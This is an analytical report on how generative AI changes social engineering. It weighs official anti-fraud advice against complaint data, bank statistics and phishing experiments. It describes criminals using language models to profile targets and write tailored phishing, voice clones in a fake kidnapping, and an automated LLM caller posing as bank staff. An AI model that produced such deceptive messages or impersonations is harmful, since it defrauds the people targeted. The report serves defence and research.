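# Which End-User Security Practices Fail Against AI-Personalized Social Engineering, and Which Still Hold

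## What do AI tools change about social engineering, and what are people told to do about it?

Social engineering means tricking someone into giving up money, information or access. The fraudster poses as a bank, a colleague or a relative, and doesn't need to exploit a software flaw. The practice is far older than AI, but since at least 2023 criminals have used generative AI (software that produces text, images, speech and video on request) to write their messages and copy the voices of people their targets know.

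Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, took a call from an unknown number on the morning of May 14, 2026. A man told her that a drug cartel was holding her daughter, and she then heard what she recognized as her daughter's voice, crying and apologizing. He kept her on the line for five and a half hours, warned that she would not see her daughter again if they lost touch, and sent her and her husband from one money-transfer counter to the next. The couple sent four payments to Mexico totaling $5,400. When the man finally said that he had released the daughter, Del Mastro phoned her and found her at work. Del Mastro recounts this in *The Worst Day of My Life* (2026), her written testimony for the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), a July hearing on fraud against older people, but does not mention AI. Quigley (2026), in *Bay Area mom out thousands after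 scammers use AI*, reports that the voice was an AI copy, while Leib (2026), in *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*, says only that AI was suspected. The case is better evidence of how such a call runs than of how the criminals made the voice.

Phishing is social engineering through a message that poses as legitimate. In generic phishing, everyone gets the same text, while spear phishing uses facts about one recipient to tailor the message. Vishing is phishing by voice call, and a voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person. Official usage is looser. The *Phishing* guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counts scam texts and phone calls as phishing, and the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) applies "vishing" to voice memos.

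In *Vishing*, a survey of research on phone fraud, Triantafyllopoulos, Spiesberger and colleagues (2025) describe a common sequence in which the attacker collects information about the target, builds a relationship, uses the information to persuade, and leaves few traces. They explain the persuasion with the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that people either examine what they are told or rely on shortcuts, such as how credible the speaker seems. Phone calls encourage shortcuts because the attacker adapts to each answer and the target has no pause to step back. The model fits a distracted person on the phone to a fake bank better than it fits Del Mastro. Under the model, personal relevance should make people think harder, yet she told Quigley that she "didn't question it at all," probably because fear and haste mattered more.

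### Reach against care

Before generative AI, a fraudster had to choose between sending crude messages to many people and careful ones to a few. A fraudster who works H hours, spends t hours on each target and deceives each target with probability p can expect H × p ÷ t victims. Taking more care raises p, but also t.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generic email to a million addresses fools one person in 100,000, which makes ten victims. A fraudster who works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour on each tailored message reaches 80 people, and if one in twenty falls for it, that makes four victims. Tailoring is worthwhile only if each of those four loses much more, so it made most sense against people such as company finance staff, who can approve large transfers. If software cuts the half hour to one minute, the same week reaches 2,400 people and finds 120 victims, or 30 if the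 software's messages work only a quarter as well as the fraudster's own. AI can therefore change who receives tailored fraud without writing better than a skilled con artist, as long as it comes fairly close in a small fraction of the time.

The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) makes the same claim in general terms, saying that the tools reduce the time and effort criminals must spend and let them reach a wider audience with believable content. It is a warning and does not measure these effects.

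The simplest change is that criminals need less writing skill. Foreign criminals who target Americans can use AI tools to translate their messages without grammatical mistakes, and the FBI notes that the tools correct errors that "might otherwise serve as warning signs of fraud."

AI tools can also shorten the research behind a scam. The NCSC warns that criminals already take personal details from social media and other public pages to make messages more convincing. A language model can pull the useful facts out of a page in seconds, much faster than a person working profile by profile. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) describes AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) that research victims, harvest their passwords and write psychologically tailored ransom notes. That example is extortion over stolen data, so it is only indirect evidence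 of what an agent could do in a scam on a family. Some scams need little research. Del Mastro's caller began by asking whether her daughter had panic attacks, which would fit a recording of someone crying even if he knew nothing about her.

Human callers are expensive. The call to Del Mastro brought in roughly $980 an hour, and at least two men took turns on the line. Industrial-scale fraud needs far more labor. According to INTERPOL, scam centers use hundreds of thousands of people, many of them forced to work there, and traffickers have taken victims from nearly 80 nationalities to staff them. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues expect automated conversational agents to replace human callers and so multiply the number of calls. INTERPOL reports that criminal marketplaces already sell chatbots that groom victims. However, a gang can use a cloned voice without an automated caller, or an automated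 caller without a cloned voice. In the Martinez case, the men did the talking, and the daughter's voice came on only twice, the second time about four hours in.

Imitating someone's voice once took a gifted mimic, but AI tools have made it easier. The figures for how little audio a clone needs come mostly from companies that sell fraud protection. INTERPOL's figure of ten seconds comes from Group-IB, a security firm, and *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) takes its figure of three seconds from McAfee. A March 2025 test by the consumer group Consumer Reports, which Arshad also describes, is better evidence of how accessible cloning is. Its researchers easily cloned a voice from publicly available audio with four of six popular products, and the only obstacle in those four was a box to tick stating that the user had the right to clone the voice.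 Paul Benda of the American Bankers Association told senators at the July hearing that a criminal can now make a convincing voice, video or text message with little skill and at very low cost (*ABA's Benda shares policy recommendations for fighting AI-enabled scams*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

Criminals still have to reach the target, tell a story that calls for money or a password, and collect the proceeds. The couple in Martinez paid through money-transfer counters in ordinary shops. It is harder to estimate how much AI adds to criminals' takings than how much labor it saves them. INTERPOL says AI-enabled schemes are 4.5 times as profitable as others, but the figure comes from a study of crypto scams by Chainalysis, a company that sells cryptocurrency tracing. Gangs that were already more profitable may also be more likely to buy AI tools.

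### What the official advice depends on

The same INTERPOL assessment says these advances have made traditional detection methods and prevention messaging "largely ineffective." It offers no test of any particular practice to support this, and it also recommends more public warnings. This blanket judgment is hard to use because the standard advice combines different defenses that work under different conditions.

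Police forces, consumer regulators and cyber agencies issue the advice, and much of it overlaps. In the United States, the FBI repeated its tips in a July 2026 alert about criminals who pose as its complaint center, and the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer regulator, has a leaflet on fake family emergencies (FTC, 2023). In Britain, advice comes from both the NCSC and Report Fraud, the police reporting service. Healthwell's *How To Spot A Scam*, from a public body in Northern Ireland, reproduces the NCSC's text on pressure tactics. INTERPOL's *Be Cyber Aware* campaign addresses the public worldwide.

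| What people should do | Who advises it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Look for spelling mistakes, odd addresses, distorted hands, lag on a call | Report Fraud, FBI | Visible flaws in the fake |
| Be wary of authority, urgency and strong emotion | Healthwell | A fake that applies more pressure than a genuine message would |
| Listen closely to tone and word choice | FBI | Recognition of a voice |
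| Send no money to people known only online or by phone | FBI | Recognition of who is a stranger |
| Post less about yourself | NCSC, FBI | Facts the attacker lacks |
| Agree on a secret word with family | FBI, FBI | A fact the attacker lacks |
| Break off and make contact through a number or address you found yourself | FBI, Report Fraud, FTC | A channel the attacker does not control |
| Pause before acting, and weigh whether the request is plausible | INTERPOL, FBI | Time to think |
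| Guide and train employees | INTERPOL | Employees who remember the lesson when a real attack comes |
| Turn on two-factor login and never pass on a code | FBI | A user who refuses every request for the code |
| Use passkeys where a service offers them | NCSC | A device that checks for the user |

In December 2024 the FBI told people to listen closely to tone and word choice to tell a loved one from a voice clone. Its December 2025 notice keeps the instruction but adds that the two "can sound nearly identical," and the July 2026 alert has the same sentence. Both later notices also say that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify, and tell anyone in doubt to contact security officials or the FBI.

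Several items depend on a second condition that is easy to miss. The rule about strangers does not cover a caller who sounds like a daughter. A family's secret word works only if criminals have not learned it and a frightened parent thinks to ask for it. Security questions, which banks and help desks use to confirm identity, also depend on secrecy, but other people may already know the answers, such as a birth date or a first school. Callback verification, which means ending a contact and reaching the supposed sender independently, requires a person who feels free to hang up, and Del Mastro's caller worked hard to keep her from feeling that way. For family emergencies, the FTC leaflet also suggests calling another relative to check the story.

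Some login protections depend more on the user's judgment than others. A one-time code is a short-lived number that the user types in at login, so a user who believes a criminal's story can read it out to them. A passkey is a credential that stays on the user's device and works only on the website it was created for, so the user has nothing to read out and a lookalike site gets nothing from the device. In April 2026 the NCSC began recommending passkeys to consumers, with a password manager and two-step verification for services that do not support them.

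### Clicks, passwords and losses

Researchers test these practices using different measures, most commonly the click rate. An employer or research team sends staff a harmless imitation of a phishing email and calculates the share of recipients who click the link. The same staff will click far more often on a well-timed message about holiday schedules than on a clumsy lottery notice, so a fall in the click rate from one test to the next may mean only that the second email was easier to spot.

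A control group deals with that problem. The researchers randomly assign people to receive the training (or other measure being tested) or go without it, then send both groups the same emails. Suppose 12 percent of trained staff click in January and 8 percent in June, a drop of a third. If the click rate among untrained colleagues fell from 12 to 9 percent over the same months, the training accounts for one percentage point of the four-point drop, and the other three came from something that affected everyone.

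A click also doesn't always lead to a theft. Someone who clicks may close the page. Someone who types in a password may have an account with a second check that stops the criminal, and a criminal who gets into an account may find nothing to take or have the transfer blocked by the bank. In another invented example, 100 of 1,000 recipients might click, 30 might disclose a password and one might lose money. This narrowing matters because different defenses act at different stages. Training aims to reduce clicks. A passkey has no effect on clicks but protects people at the point where they would otherwise have given away a password, so it would appear worthless in a study that measured only clicks. In a scam like the one in Martinez, which involves no link or password, the loss is the only one of these stages that occurs.

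Suspicion also has drawbacks. An employee who ignores every email will never click a phishing link but cannot do the job. Experiments that ask people to judge messages or voices therefore need to include genuine ones and should report how often participants reject them. Otherwise, the results can't distinguish general distrust from skill at detecting fakes.

Ethics committees do not let researchers take participants' money, so experiments rarely measure real losses. Incident data do record losses, or at least complaints. The FBI, for example, received more than 22,000 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, according to Huffman (2026), *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*. But these data are incomplete. INTERPOL points to research finding that shame and fear of blame keep victims of romance scams from reporting, and a person who hung up, called a relative back and lost nothing has little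 reason to file a complaint.

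## How much recorded fraud involves AI?

In the United States, complaints that mention AI account for about 4 percent of the money people reported losing to internet crime in 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, the first with a section on AI, lists 22,364 complaints tagged "AI Related" out of roughly a million, with losses of $893 million out of $20.877 billion. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects the complaints, did not record the tag in 2023 or 2024, so the figures can't show a trend.

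| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0m | $8,649m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3m | $3,047m | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5m | $2,135m | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0m | $929m | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6m | $363m | 3.5% |
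| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1m | $798m | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9m | $122m | 2.4% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | $893.3m | $20,877m | 4.3% |

Investment fraud makes up 71 percent of AI-related losses, compared with 41 percent of all losses. The FBI describes criminals who use AI to generate thousands of unique conversations and who promote fake investment clubs with synthetic videos of celebrities and company executives. Victims of these long-running scams usually pay in stages, so most of the recorded AI-related losses did not happen in a single panicked phone call.

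AI-related investment complaints involved more money on average, about $145,000 against $119,000 for investment fraud generally. AI may help criminals take more from each victim, but people who lose more may also investigate for longer and write fuller complaints, making them more likely to mention AI.

Business email compromise is fraud in which someone poses as an executive, colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. Only 135 complaints about it mentioned AI. Their losses averaged about $224,000 but made up just 1 percent of all reported losses from this fraud.

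Cloned-voice family emergency scams get the most press but make up a very small part of recorded losses. The FBI reports over $5 million lost to "distress" calls, less than 1 percent of the AI-related total, and doesn't say that every caller used a cloned voice. That $5 million is probably part of the $19 million in the table, because the FBI gives the figure in a paragraph on romance scams and its definition of confidence fraud includes scams on grandparents.

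Dollar totals make these calls look rarer than they are, because each victim can usually pay only what they can raise in a few hours. If every family had lost $5,400, as the Del Mastros did in Martinez, $5 million would mean more than 900 families. The same sum would equal the losses in only about 35 average AI-related investment cases.

People over 60 reported $352 million of the AI-related losses, or 39 percent. That is close to their 37 percent share of losses from all internet crime, so AI does not seem to have raised their share much. But they filed only 14 percent of the AI-related complaints, compared with 20 percent of all complaints. Criminals may use AI on them less often, or older victims may be less likely to suspect that AI was used.

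The FBI's breakdown of AI-related complaints by crime type is incomplete. The FBI assigns one crime type to each complaint, but the types it lists add up to only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million in losses, leaving out nearly 8,900 complaints and $95 million. The number of complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency is also inconsistent, at 7,623 in one table and 8,712 in another. The main finding still holds, because investment fraud would make up between 71 and 81 percent of AI-related losses wherever the missing money belongs, but the figures for smaller categories are less reliable.

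### Why the count can be too high or too low

The FBI applies the tag when a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence." The tag therefore reflects what people wrote, which may differ from the methods criminals used.

Some of the tagged losses had little to do with AI-written messages or cloned voices. Someone who lost savings to a sham fund that claimed to trade with AI would meet the definition even if the fraudster typed every message by hand. A parent fooled by a good human mimic might also meet it if they had read about voice cloning and assumed the voice was fake. The total also includes complaints that are not about social engineering, including 763 about harassment or stalking.

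Even when criminals did use AI, it may not have caused the loss. A romance scammer might use an AI-generated profile picture and then spend three months writing to the victim without AI. A stolen photograph would probably have worked as well, but the whole loss counts toward the AI-related total.

Complaint counts can also miss fraud that used AI, because a good fake gives victims no sign of it. Someone who receives a fluent email from a supposed supplier cannot tell whether a criminal or a language model wrote it. A cloned voice is easier to suspect, but often only after the victim learns that the relative is safe. Deborah Del Mastro's testimony does not mention AI, so a complaint in the same words would not have met the FBI's definition.

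The FBI argues that AI-related fraud is heavily undercounted because many victims don't realize how far AI is involved. Its evidence is that AI-related investment losses were $632 million, while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion. But the same gap would exist if most investment fraudsters did not use AI, or used it only for minor tasks. The FBI may well be right, but its conclusion needs other evidence, such as investigations of the gangs themselves.

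To see how much these errors matter, let v be the share of the AI-related losses in which criminals actually used AI, and let m be the share of all reported losses involving AI in which the victim mentioned it. The reported losses that involved AI are then $893 million × v ÷ m. If v is 50 percent and m is 90 percent, the result is about $500 million, or 2.4 percent of all reported losses. If v is 70 percent and m is 25 percent, it is $2.5 billion, or 12 percent. These inputs are hypothetical, and the FBI publishes neither share. Based on the complaints alone, AI use could be half as common as the official figure implies or several times more common.

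Many victims also never file a complaint. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that online scams and crimes cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group builds on the FBI's data, and both of its figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's. It appears to have scaled everything up by one factor, so AI's share stays at about 4 percent. This is a reasonable way to allow for underreporting in general, but it assumes that people deceived with AI report at the same rate as other victims and adds no separate evidence about AI.

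### Counts that do not separate AI

Other institutions classify fraud by the story the criminal told or how the criminal got in. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025. Of this, £576 million was lost to authorized payment scams, in which criminals trick victims into sending the money themselves. UK Finance divides these scams into eight types, none of which is defined by the use of AI.

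Its figures still allow an indirect check. Impersonation losses fell in Britain, whereas they should have risen if cloned voices and flawless messages were producing a wave of successful impersonation. Losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff dropped to £55.5 million and losses to other impersonation to £36.9 million, both the lowest since 2020. Losses to people posing as a company's chief executive were £5.6 million, the lowest since 2021. Investment scam losses rose 40 percent to a record £221.5 million, and losses to purchase, romance and advance-fee scams also reached records.

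Banks may have stopped more of the impersonators' payments, so the fall does not prove that the impersonators became less convincing. UK Finance credits investment in prevention and customer education for the fall. It says that warnings and checks on the recipient's name can catch a payment meant for someone else, but do little when the victim trusts the actual recipient. BioCatch, a fraud-detection company that contributed a foreword, recorded 62 percent more scam attempts at nine British institutions in 2025, while UK Finance's count of successful authorized scams rose only 7 percent. The comparison is rough because BioCatch sells detection software and counts differently from the banks. The British figures are evidence against a surge in successful impersonation, but attempts could still have risen steeply.

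The rise in investment scams is also hard to attribute to AI. UK Finance records a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, and victims can take years to notice, so some of the scams behind the 2025 losses began well before criminals had today's tools. UK Finance doubts that this delay alone explains the increase.

Its data on where scams begin leave it unclear whether phone scams have declined. In the subset of cases with this information, scams that started through telecommunications accounted for 45 percent of losses in 2022 and 28 percent in 2025. But the share of losses with no known origin rose from 4 to 24 percent over the same years, so more phone scams may have been counted as unknown.

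The broadest count for organizations comes from the American telecoms company Verizon, which gathers cases from almost a hundred contributors. Its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches between October 2024 and November 2025. Social engineering was the main pattern in 16 percent of them, which made it the third most common. Verizon reports that attackers now use generative AI to choose targets, get into systems and write malware, but the summary doesn't give the share of breaches that involved AI.

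Some of Verizon's AI evidence comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which examined 832 accounts that criminals and other attackers had used for hacking. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, banned all of them between March 2025 and March 2026. Logs from such accounts are better evidence that attackers used AI than a victim's guess, because the company can see the requests. However, they cover only the people one company caught, and they can't be used to tell whether anyone fell for the resulting message. The study also concerns hacking techniques more than scams on households.

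AARP, which represents older Americans, cites the US Federal Trade Commission's figure of $7.9 billion for investment scams in 2025, the commission's largest category of loss. That is close to the FBI's $8.6 billion, although the two totals may overlap because a victim can complain to both agencies. For AI-related losses, AARP uses the FBI's $893 million. The similar totals for investment fraud don't provide a second measurement of AI's role in it.

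### An automated caller in Mexico

Investigators sometimes find the criminals' own software, so they don't have to rely on what victims noticed. In August 2026 the security firm Group-IB published an analysis of Balonx Sistema, a service that rents phishing tools by the week to criminals who target customers of more than 20 Mexican financial institutions. Its operator had left program code exposed online. Group-IB found a separate module for automated voice phishing among the tools.

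The module dials numbers from a list. When someone answers, software transcribes their speech, a language model writes a reply, and a synthetic voice speaks it in the role of a bank representative. This repeats until the call ends, and a human supervisor can listen in secretly. By default, the system handles 30 calls at once, whereas the call to Del Mastro took at least two men.

Group-IB concludes that one operator could run hundreds of simultaneous calls, but it projects that figure from the system's design, and the default it found was much lower. It also says that most victims could not tell the system from a human caller, but it reports no listening test.

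Group-IB saw campaigns set up in the module against several banks and a list of phone numbers tied to one of them. It does not report how many people answered or lost money. It mentions more than 1,100 sets of stolen credentials and financial details, but these came from the wider phishing service, which collects them through fake bank pages, so they don't measure the automated caller's success.

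Someone who lost money to an AI caller posing as a bank employee would probably tell their bank that an employee had called. Unless they suspected the caller was a machine, the bank would record the case as ordinary bank impersonation.

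## Can people still spot a phishing email by its warning signs?

Cue-spotting means judging a message by its warning signs, such as the spelling mistakes and odd addresses that Report Fraud lists in its advice. Language models affect this practice more directly than any other because they are best at writing clean text that fits the context.

Some warning signs are on the surface of the message, such as spelling errors, a "Dear customer" greeting, an odd tone or a threat that the account will close tonight. Others, called context cues, appear only when the reader considers whether this sender would normally make this request through this channel. For example, an email from a finance director asking for gift cards may be perfectly written, but an employee may know that the director always phones about money.

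Awareness training covers both kinds of warning sign but often reduces them to a checklist. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) list six features that trainers commonly discuss: a link, an attachment, no greeting by name, pressure to respond quickly, a sender outside the organization and a request for private details. They wrote a set of practice emails for researchers and put some of these features into the legitimate ones, because real workplace mail has them too. They drew partly on the Phish Scale, a method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for rating how hard a phishing email is to detect, but left out its "premise alignment," which is roughly how well the story fits the recipient's work. This fit is harder to record as a yes-or-no feature because the same email can suit one employee's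 job and not another's.

### What a spelling mistake is worth

Before language models, poor grammar, misspellings and odd word combinations often made phishing easy to identify, according to *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025). *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, finds that language models reduce obvious errors but can leave in small imperfections that make the text look authentic.

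An example with invented figures shows what this does to a reader. Suppose that one email in 100 is phishing, and that errors appear in 50 percent of phishing emails and 5 percent of honest ones. AI tools then cut the error rate in phishing to 5 percent. Out of 10,000 emails, the numbers would be:

| | Phishing emails | Honest emails | Chance that such an email is phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, before AI | 50 | 495 | 9.2% |
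| Clean text, before AI | 50 | 9,405 | 0.5% |
| Errors, after AI | 5 | 495 | 1.0% |
| Clean text, after AI | 95 | 9,405 | 1.0% |

Before AI, an error in an email's text raised the chance that it was phishing from 1 percent to about 9 percent, and clean text lowered it to about 0.5 percent. An error was still far from proof, since about ten out of eleven emails with errors were legitimate.

After AI, errors are equally common in phishing and legitimate mail, so an email has a 1 percent chance of being phishing whether or not it contains errors. A reader who still relies on spelling is now worse off than one who ignores it, because clean text leads them to put the risk at 0.5 percent when it is 1 percent, and 95 of the 100 phishing emails have clean text.

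Some criminals will keep writing their own emails. If AI tools wrote only half of the phishing emails in this example, an error would still raise the chance that an email is phishing to about 5 percent, while error-free text would lower it only to about 0.8 percent. Errors therefore remain a reason for suspicion as long as some criminals make them, but their absence is no longer a good reason to feel safer.

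Real emails show a similar pattern. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) used three language models to judge whether emails read like natural, grammatical human writing. Of 3,937 real spear-phishing emails, 51 percent passed, compared with about 99 percent of legitimate business emails and practically all of nearly 18,000 AI-written phishing emails. Language models may favor prose like their own, but in a check of 150 emails, their verdicts on all the qualities they rated agreed with those of two human annotators about 98 percent of the time.

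### An experiment on a whole university

People may not click on a phishing email just because its text is clean. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested whether people click, using 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular phishing exercises.

Their software started with only an email address. It searched the web for the address, and a language model picked out facts about the person from the first five results. Another model condensed the facts into a profile. The software then chose a suitable sender from a list of invented people and wrote a short email with a link. Most of the emails were about university matters, such as conference invitations, seminars and offers to collaborate. The researchers used small models they could run on their own hardware.

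For comparison, a senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote 100 personalized emails by hand from the same sort of information, spending five minutes researching and two minutes writing each one. Other employees received a generic email, either a hand-written password notice for the university's file-sharing service or a GPT-4o-written invitation to a survey on internal communication.

| Type of email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Clicks per email sent | Clicks per email delivered |
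|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Personalized by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by hand | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

The published click rates are 10.0 percent for AI-personalized emails, 24.2 percent for hand-personalized ones, and 3.7 and 4.1 percent for the generic ones. The 10.0 percent is a share of emails sent, while the other three are shares of emails delivered. The AI-personalized rate is 10.4 percent of delivered emails, so the published figure slightly understates the effect of AI personalization.

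How the researchers assigned recipients matters more. Their search found nothing about 3,731 employees, so the software could not tailor emails to them, and they all received generic ones. These employees make up 86 percent of the generic groups. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization "almost triples" the click rate, but they are largely comparing people who have a public profile with people who don't.

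The researchers allowed for this problem by randomly choosing 600 of the employees with public information to receive generic emails instead. This group's results, given here per email delivered, make a fairer comparison.

| Public information found | Personalized by AI | Generic |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) |
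| Most | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| All three groups | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) | 5.9% (32 of 547) |
| None | none sent | 3.6% (112 of 3,106) |

Among people with public information about them, AI personalization raised the click rate from 5.9 to 10.4 percent. This 4.5-point increase is too large to be chance, but the true increase could be about 2 to 7 points because the comparison included only 32 clicks on generic emails. People without public information clicked on generic emails less often, perhaps because more of them rarely used their accounts. Only 83 percent of the emails sent to them arrived, compared with 91 percent of the generic emails sent to people with public information.

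Even in this comparison, the emails differed in topic as well as personalization. The generic ones were about a password and a survey, while the tailored ones offered conferences and collaborations. Some people may have clicked because the topic interested them, and might have done so without the personal details.

The employees with the most public information were the least likely to click on an AI-personalized email. They clicked 6.3 percent of the time, about as often as similar colleagues clicked on a generic email. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models handled long profiles badly, paraphrasing and drifting off topic, but repeated the few facts they had when given short profiles. Their measurements support this only modestly, since the typical email reused 17 percent of the words in the profile for the richest profiles and 18 percent for the others. Well-known academics may also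 get more conference invitations and ignore most of them, which would not stop them from answering a university survey. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Hand-written personalized emails had more than twice the click rate of the AI's, but the software got more clicks per hour. The researcher got 24 clicks in 11 hours and 40 minutes, about two an hour. The software took about 45 seconds per email, or about eight clicks an hour on one rented graphics processor, with nobody writing. Czybik and colleagues put the cost at under $0.03 per email, or roughly 30 cents per click. The invented example at the start assumed that software would come out ahead even if it did only a quarter as well as a skilled fraudster, and here its click rate was about two-fifths of the researcher's.

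The researchers also report that the university's spam filter and threat-detection system flagged only one of 3,949 emails. This is weak evidence about filters because the researchers had put their sending server on the filter's list of approved senders so that the emails would arrive, an advantage criminals don't have. The result does suggest that the wording of the emails contained little that a filter would flag.

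Czybik and colleagues regard their click rates as a lower bound. A week earlier, the employees had received a warning, training material and an instruction to delete suspicious emails, and the university ran such exercises regularly. Stronger models would probably also write better emails. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models. But the filter would block some of a real attacker's emails, so the rate per email sent could be lower than in the experiment.

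People who clicked could fill in a questionnaire. Among the 19 who did, those who had received an AI-personalized email mostly found it plausible and felt little pressure to click. Nineteen responses are too few for firm conclusions, but a reader who relies on signs of pressure to spot phishing would miss a calm invitation.

### Why a smaller study found 54 percent

A much higher and more widely circulated figure comes from *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 101 volunteers through flyers and university mailing lists, offered each a $5 gift card or donation, and randomly divided them into four groups. In the group that received an ordinary spam email, which the researchers had toned down until email programs accepted it, 12 percent clicked. The click rate was 54 percent for an email written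 by human experts, 54 percent for emails that an AI tool researched and wrote on its own, and 56 percent when a person checked the AI's work and corrected it where necessary.

The groups had about 25 people each. The percentages correspond to 14 of 26 people clicking in the AI emails and 3 of 26 in the spam. That difference is too large to put down to chance, but the true click rate for the AI emails could plausibly be from about 35 to 71 percent.

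The tie between AI and human experts is less certain than it looks. A formatting fault expanded the links in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72 percent of the people who received those clicked, compared with about 5 of the other 13 (38 percent). The experts also wrote about a broad research project meant to suit many fields, while the AI tool researched each person separately. At Braunschweig, the human writer tailored every email and clearly beat the AI, which was also running on weaker models.

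Several differences between the studies help explain why one found 54 percent and the other 10 percent:

- Heiding and colleagues asked volunteers for their university and field when they signed up. This gave the AI tool a correct starting point, and its profiles were accurate and sufficient in 88 percent of cases.
- The volunteers knew that they would receive "targeted marketing emails" for a study. An unsolicited message about their own field was therefore just what they expected, whereas the Braunschweig employees were expecting phishing.
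- The AI emails came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model than those at Braunschweig, with detailed instructions that the researchers had refined through testing.
- People who had just signed up for a study were probably reading their email. Some of the Braunschweig accounts may have belonged to people on vacation or no longer in the job.

Even the toned-down spam had a 12 percent click rate, about twice the rate for generic emails among comparable Braunschweig employees. This comparison is shaky because it rests on only three clicks, but it fits the idea that the setting itself made people more willing to click. The Braunschweig rate is the better guide for an employer whose staff have been warned. The higher rate may be more accurate for people expecting messages from strangers, such as job applicants.

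Microsoft (2025), in its *Digital Defense Report 2025*, cites an early version of the study for a claim that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. A Microsoft summary of the report gives the 54 percent as the click-through rate for "AI-automated phishing emails," a 4.5-fold increase. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* repeats the figures as a general finding, as does PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often*, whose full headline adds "than human ones." That headline is wrong even for the original study, where the 4.5-fold increase was over recycled spam and emails by human experts did just as well as the AI ones.

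The profit figure has even weaker support. Nobody in the study lost money, so Heiding and colleagues had to assume how often a click leads to a payment. They used the rates at which legitimate online marketing turns visitors into customers, with 2.35 percent as the middle value.

The same study also tested whether language models can spot phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged about 97 percent of 363 phishing emails, including every AI-written one, and none of 18 legitimate ones. GPT-4o caught only 15 percent of the AI emails that had gone to the volunteers. Claude's result is encouraging, but 18 legitimate emails are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A tool that wrongly flagged 15 percent of legitimate mail would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of 18. In a mailbox where one email in 100 is phishing, that tool would raise about 15 false alarms for every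 phishing email it caught.

### When personal details help and when they backfire

The experiments that measured clicks show that tailoring works on average, but not which details make it effective. For *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues asked 180 working adults in the United States for their name, employer, job title and duties, the first name of a coworker and a project they shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each person at four levels of detail. The first level mentioned only the workplace, the second added the person's name and job title, the third their duties, and the fourth the coworker and the project. Participants, who knew the emails were simulated phishing, rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

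| Details in the email | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Plus name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Plus duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Plus coworker and project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Each extra level of detail added about 2.4 points to the rating and raised the odds of choosing to open the link by 28 percent. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so one more level would raise a 32 percent chance of opening the link to about 37 percent. The effect was uneven across levels, however. A name and job title made no clear difference to either measure, and only the emails that mentioned a coworker and project clearly increased the intention to click.

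The details also changed what people would do when they weren't fooled. About half would investigate at every level, but the share who would report the email fell from 37 to 28 percent, while the share who would delete it rose from 14 to 20 percent. Across all emails, including those whose links people would open, reporting fell from about 25 to 16 percent. Reporting an email lets the security team warn everyone else, while deleting it protects only one person. With fewer reports, a tailored campaign may go unnoticed for longer even where it fools few people.

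Participants explained what made the most and least convincing emails work or fail. Francia and colleagues grouped the comments by theme and counted how often each theme was cited for or against the email.

| Theme | Made the email convincing | Raised suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit, favor or reward | 72 | 23 |
| Personal relevance | 220 | 109 |
| Urgency or pressure | 43 | 39 |
| Style and tone | 152 | 174 |
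| Sender | 61 | 84 |
| What the email asked for | 38 | 123 |
| Channel | 4 | 58 |

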